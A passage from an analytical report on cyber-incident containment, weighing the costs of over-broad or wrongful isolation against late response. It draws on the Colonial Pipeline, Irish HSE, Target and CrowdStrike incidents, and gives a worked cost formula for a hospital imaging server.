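The containment was a response to a real attack, so it wasn't wrongful, but it may have been broader than necessary. The ransomware was in the company's office network, and a month later investigators had found no evidence that the attackers had gone after the physical systems or meant to. The executives didn't know this on 7 May. According to Stars and Stripes, they feared the intruders might move through the company's infrastructure and cause damage that would take even longer to repair.

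A second approver would have had the same information and would probably have agreed. In June, Blount still called the shutdown the right decision. Cutting the links between the office network and the pipeline's controls would have been a narrower step, but his testimony does not rule out that the malware had already crossed. Colonial had to know whether its controls were clean before it could safely resume pumping. Stopping the pipeline took 15 minutes and restarting it took almost 600 times as long, so faster checks of the control network would have reduced the disruption far more than a more careful decision to stop.

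The HSE's order to power down may also have been unnecessarily broad and deprived Hospital B of radiotherapy for several days, but PwC's review is too inconsistent to establish this. In one finding, PwC writes that an outside firm confirmed the ransomware had not affected the hospital, and that a local decision then let it resume critical radiotherapy within the first week. But in its timeline PwC lists Hospital B among the places where the attacker ran the ransomware, and in its summary it mentions encrypted files there. Perhaps the outside firm checked only some of the systems.

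The HSE nearly made a clearer mistake the day before the ransomware. When Beaumont hospital warned that malicious activity was coming from the HSE, the HSE investigated and wrongly concluded that the hospital was the source. Nobody seems to have disconnected the hospital as a result. Doing so would have cut off an organisation that was already fighting the intruder and left his servers at the HSE untouched.

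Fear of wrongful action may have contributed to Target's late response. *Target ignored its own warning system* (2014) quotes a Reuters report in which two experts said that the vast majority of FireEye's customers switched off automatic deletion because it was known for mistaking harmless data for malware, which could halt email and web traffic. The experts gave no figures for how often this happened. If they were right, a product's false alarms can do harm long after the interruption is over, because customers turn off its automatic response and then fail to act themselves.

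The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, which often comes up in arguments about automatic security software, happened when the company distributed a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. It was not a wrongful containment, because no person or program had judged those machines to be under attack or proposed isolating them. Trying the update on a small number of machines first would probably have stopped it, but a checkpoint for containment would not have. The outage shows how much damage one vendor can do when it has privileged access to many customers' machines, which is a reason to limit how many machines an automatic rule can isolate at once.

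### Putting a cost on a wrongful isolation

Organisations can easily set C too low in the cost inequality by counting only the minutes a machine was isolated. C should include every loss that would not have occurred if the defenders had left the machine alone.

Estimating the effect of isolating a machine starts with the services that depend on it and the people who use those services. The HSE had no complete register of its applications, so during the response it had to find out who owned some of them and what they were for. Without this information, an organisation can't tell an approver what isolating a server will do or write a sensible rule for isolating it automatically.

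The duration should run until the service works normally again, which can be long after someone releases the machine. Staff may then have a backlog to clear or paper records to enter. A simple version is

C = hourly loss × hours of outage + cost of the backlog + cost of the repair work.

Suppose software wrongly isolates a hospital's imaging server at 09:00, and each hour without it costs $6,000. An analyst releases the server at 09:40, but its connections to other systems don't work again until 11:00. The department then runs at half capacity until 15:00 while it catches up, and staff spend ten hours on repairs at $100 an hour.

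| Part of the cost | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Outage | 2 hours × $6,000 | $12,000 |
| Backlog | 4 hours × $3,000 | $12,000 |
| Repair work | 10 hours × $100 | $1,000 |
| Total | | $25,000 |

If the hospital counts only the 40 minutes of isolation, the cost is $4,000. With that cost, a reviewer who takes 15 minutes, and the other illustrative values used earlier, the hospital would isolate the server at once if more than 0.8% of such alerts were real. With the full cost of $25,000, the threshold is about 5%. If it used the lower figure, the hospital would automate a decision that it should leave to a person.

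The main loss from containing accounts is usually people's time. If each of the 4,500 password resets at Beaumont took a staff member 20 minutes, they took 1,500 hours in total. That was worthwhile during a real attack, from which the HSE needed more than four months to recover, but all of that time would have been wasted after a false alarm.

A fair estimate of the harm from overly broad containment excludes losses that a real attack would have caused anyway. HSE managers reported that the attackers had encrypted 80% of the IT environment, so only the remaining 20% could have kept working without the shutdown, and only if the ransomware had spread no further. The ransom of nearly $4.5 million that Colonial paid was likewise a cost of the attack, not of stopping the pipeline.

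Safety effects are better recorded separately than converted into dollars. Irish doctors and nurses had to treat patients without their usual imaging and test results, and a week after the attack the State Claims Agency had to confirm that its indemnity scheme covered decisions made in those conditions. For a wrongful isolation, a hospital could count delayed treatments, diverted ambulances and any harm to patients, and set a limit on each that no saving can override. The same measures apply to late containment, since ransomware disables the same systems for longer.

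### Why published cases can't give rates

None of the organisations here had a documented approval request that waited while an attacker spread, and none had a clear case of wrongful isolation by software. This doesn't show that either problem is rare. Incidents become public because they went badly, affected many people or led to an inquiry. When a manager approves an isolation in three minutes and this stops the intruder, the organisation usually has nothing to announce.

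Published incident reports can greatly overstate how often approval comes too late. Suppose approvers answer 950 of 1,000 requests about real attacks in time and 50 too late. If ten of the late cases and one of the timely ones lead to published reports, about 91% of the published cases involve late approval, although the true share is 5%.

Brief wrongful isolations are even less likely to appear in public incident reports. If an employee loses access to a laptop for half an hour, the only record may be a closed ticket. The vendor has little reason to publicise the mistake, and the customer may not want to reveal which security product it uses. Vendors choose case studies in which their software stopped an attack. A SOC therefore can't learn from either incident reports or case studies whether to expect something like the two wrongful actions a day in Canale's simulation.

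Inquiries also start from a known attack, so nearly all the alerts they find turn out to have been real, but staff at the time saw those alerts among many others. *Target ignored its own warning system* mentions that intruders at another retailer, Neiman Marcus, set off almost 60,000 alarms, which staff took for false positives and ignored. To judge whether ignoring an alert was unreasonable, an investigator would need to know how many similar alerts had been false. At the HSE, the ransomware encrypted the server that collected the antivirus alerts, and the server could not be recovered.
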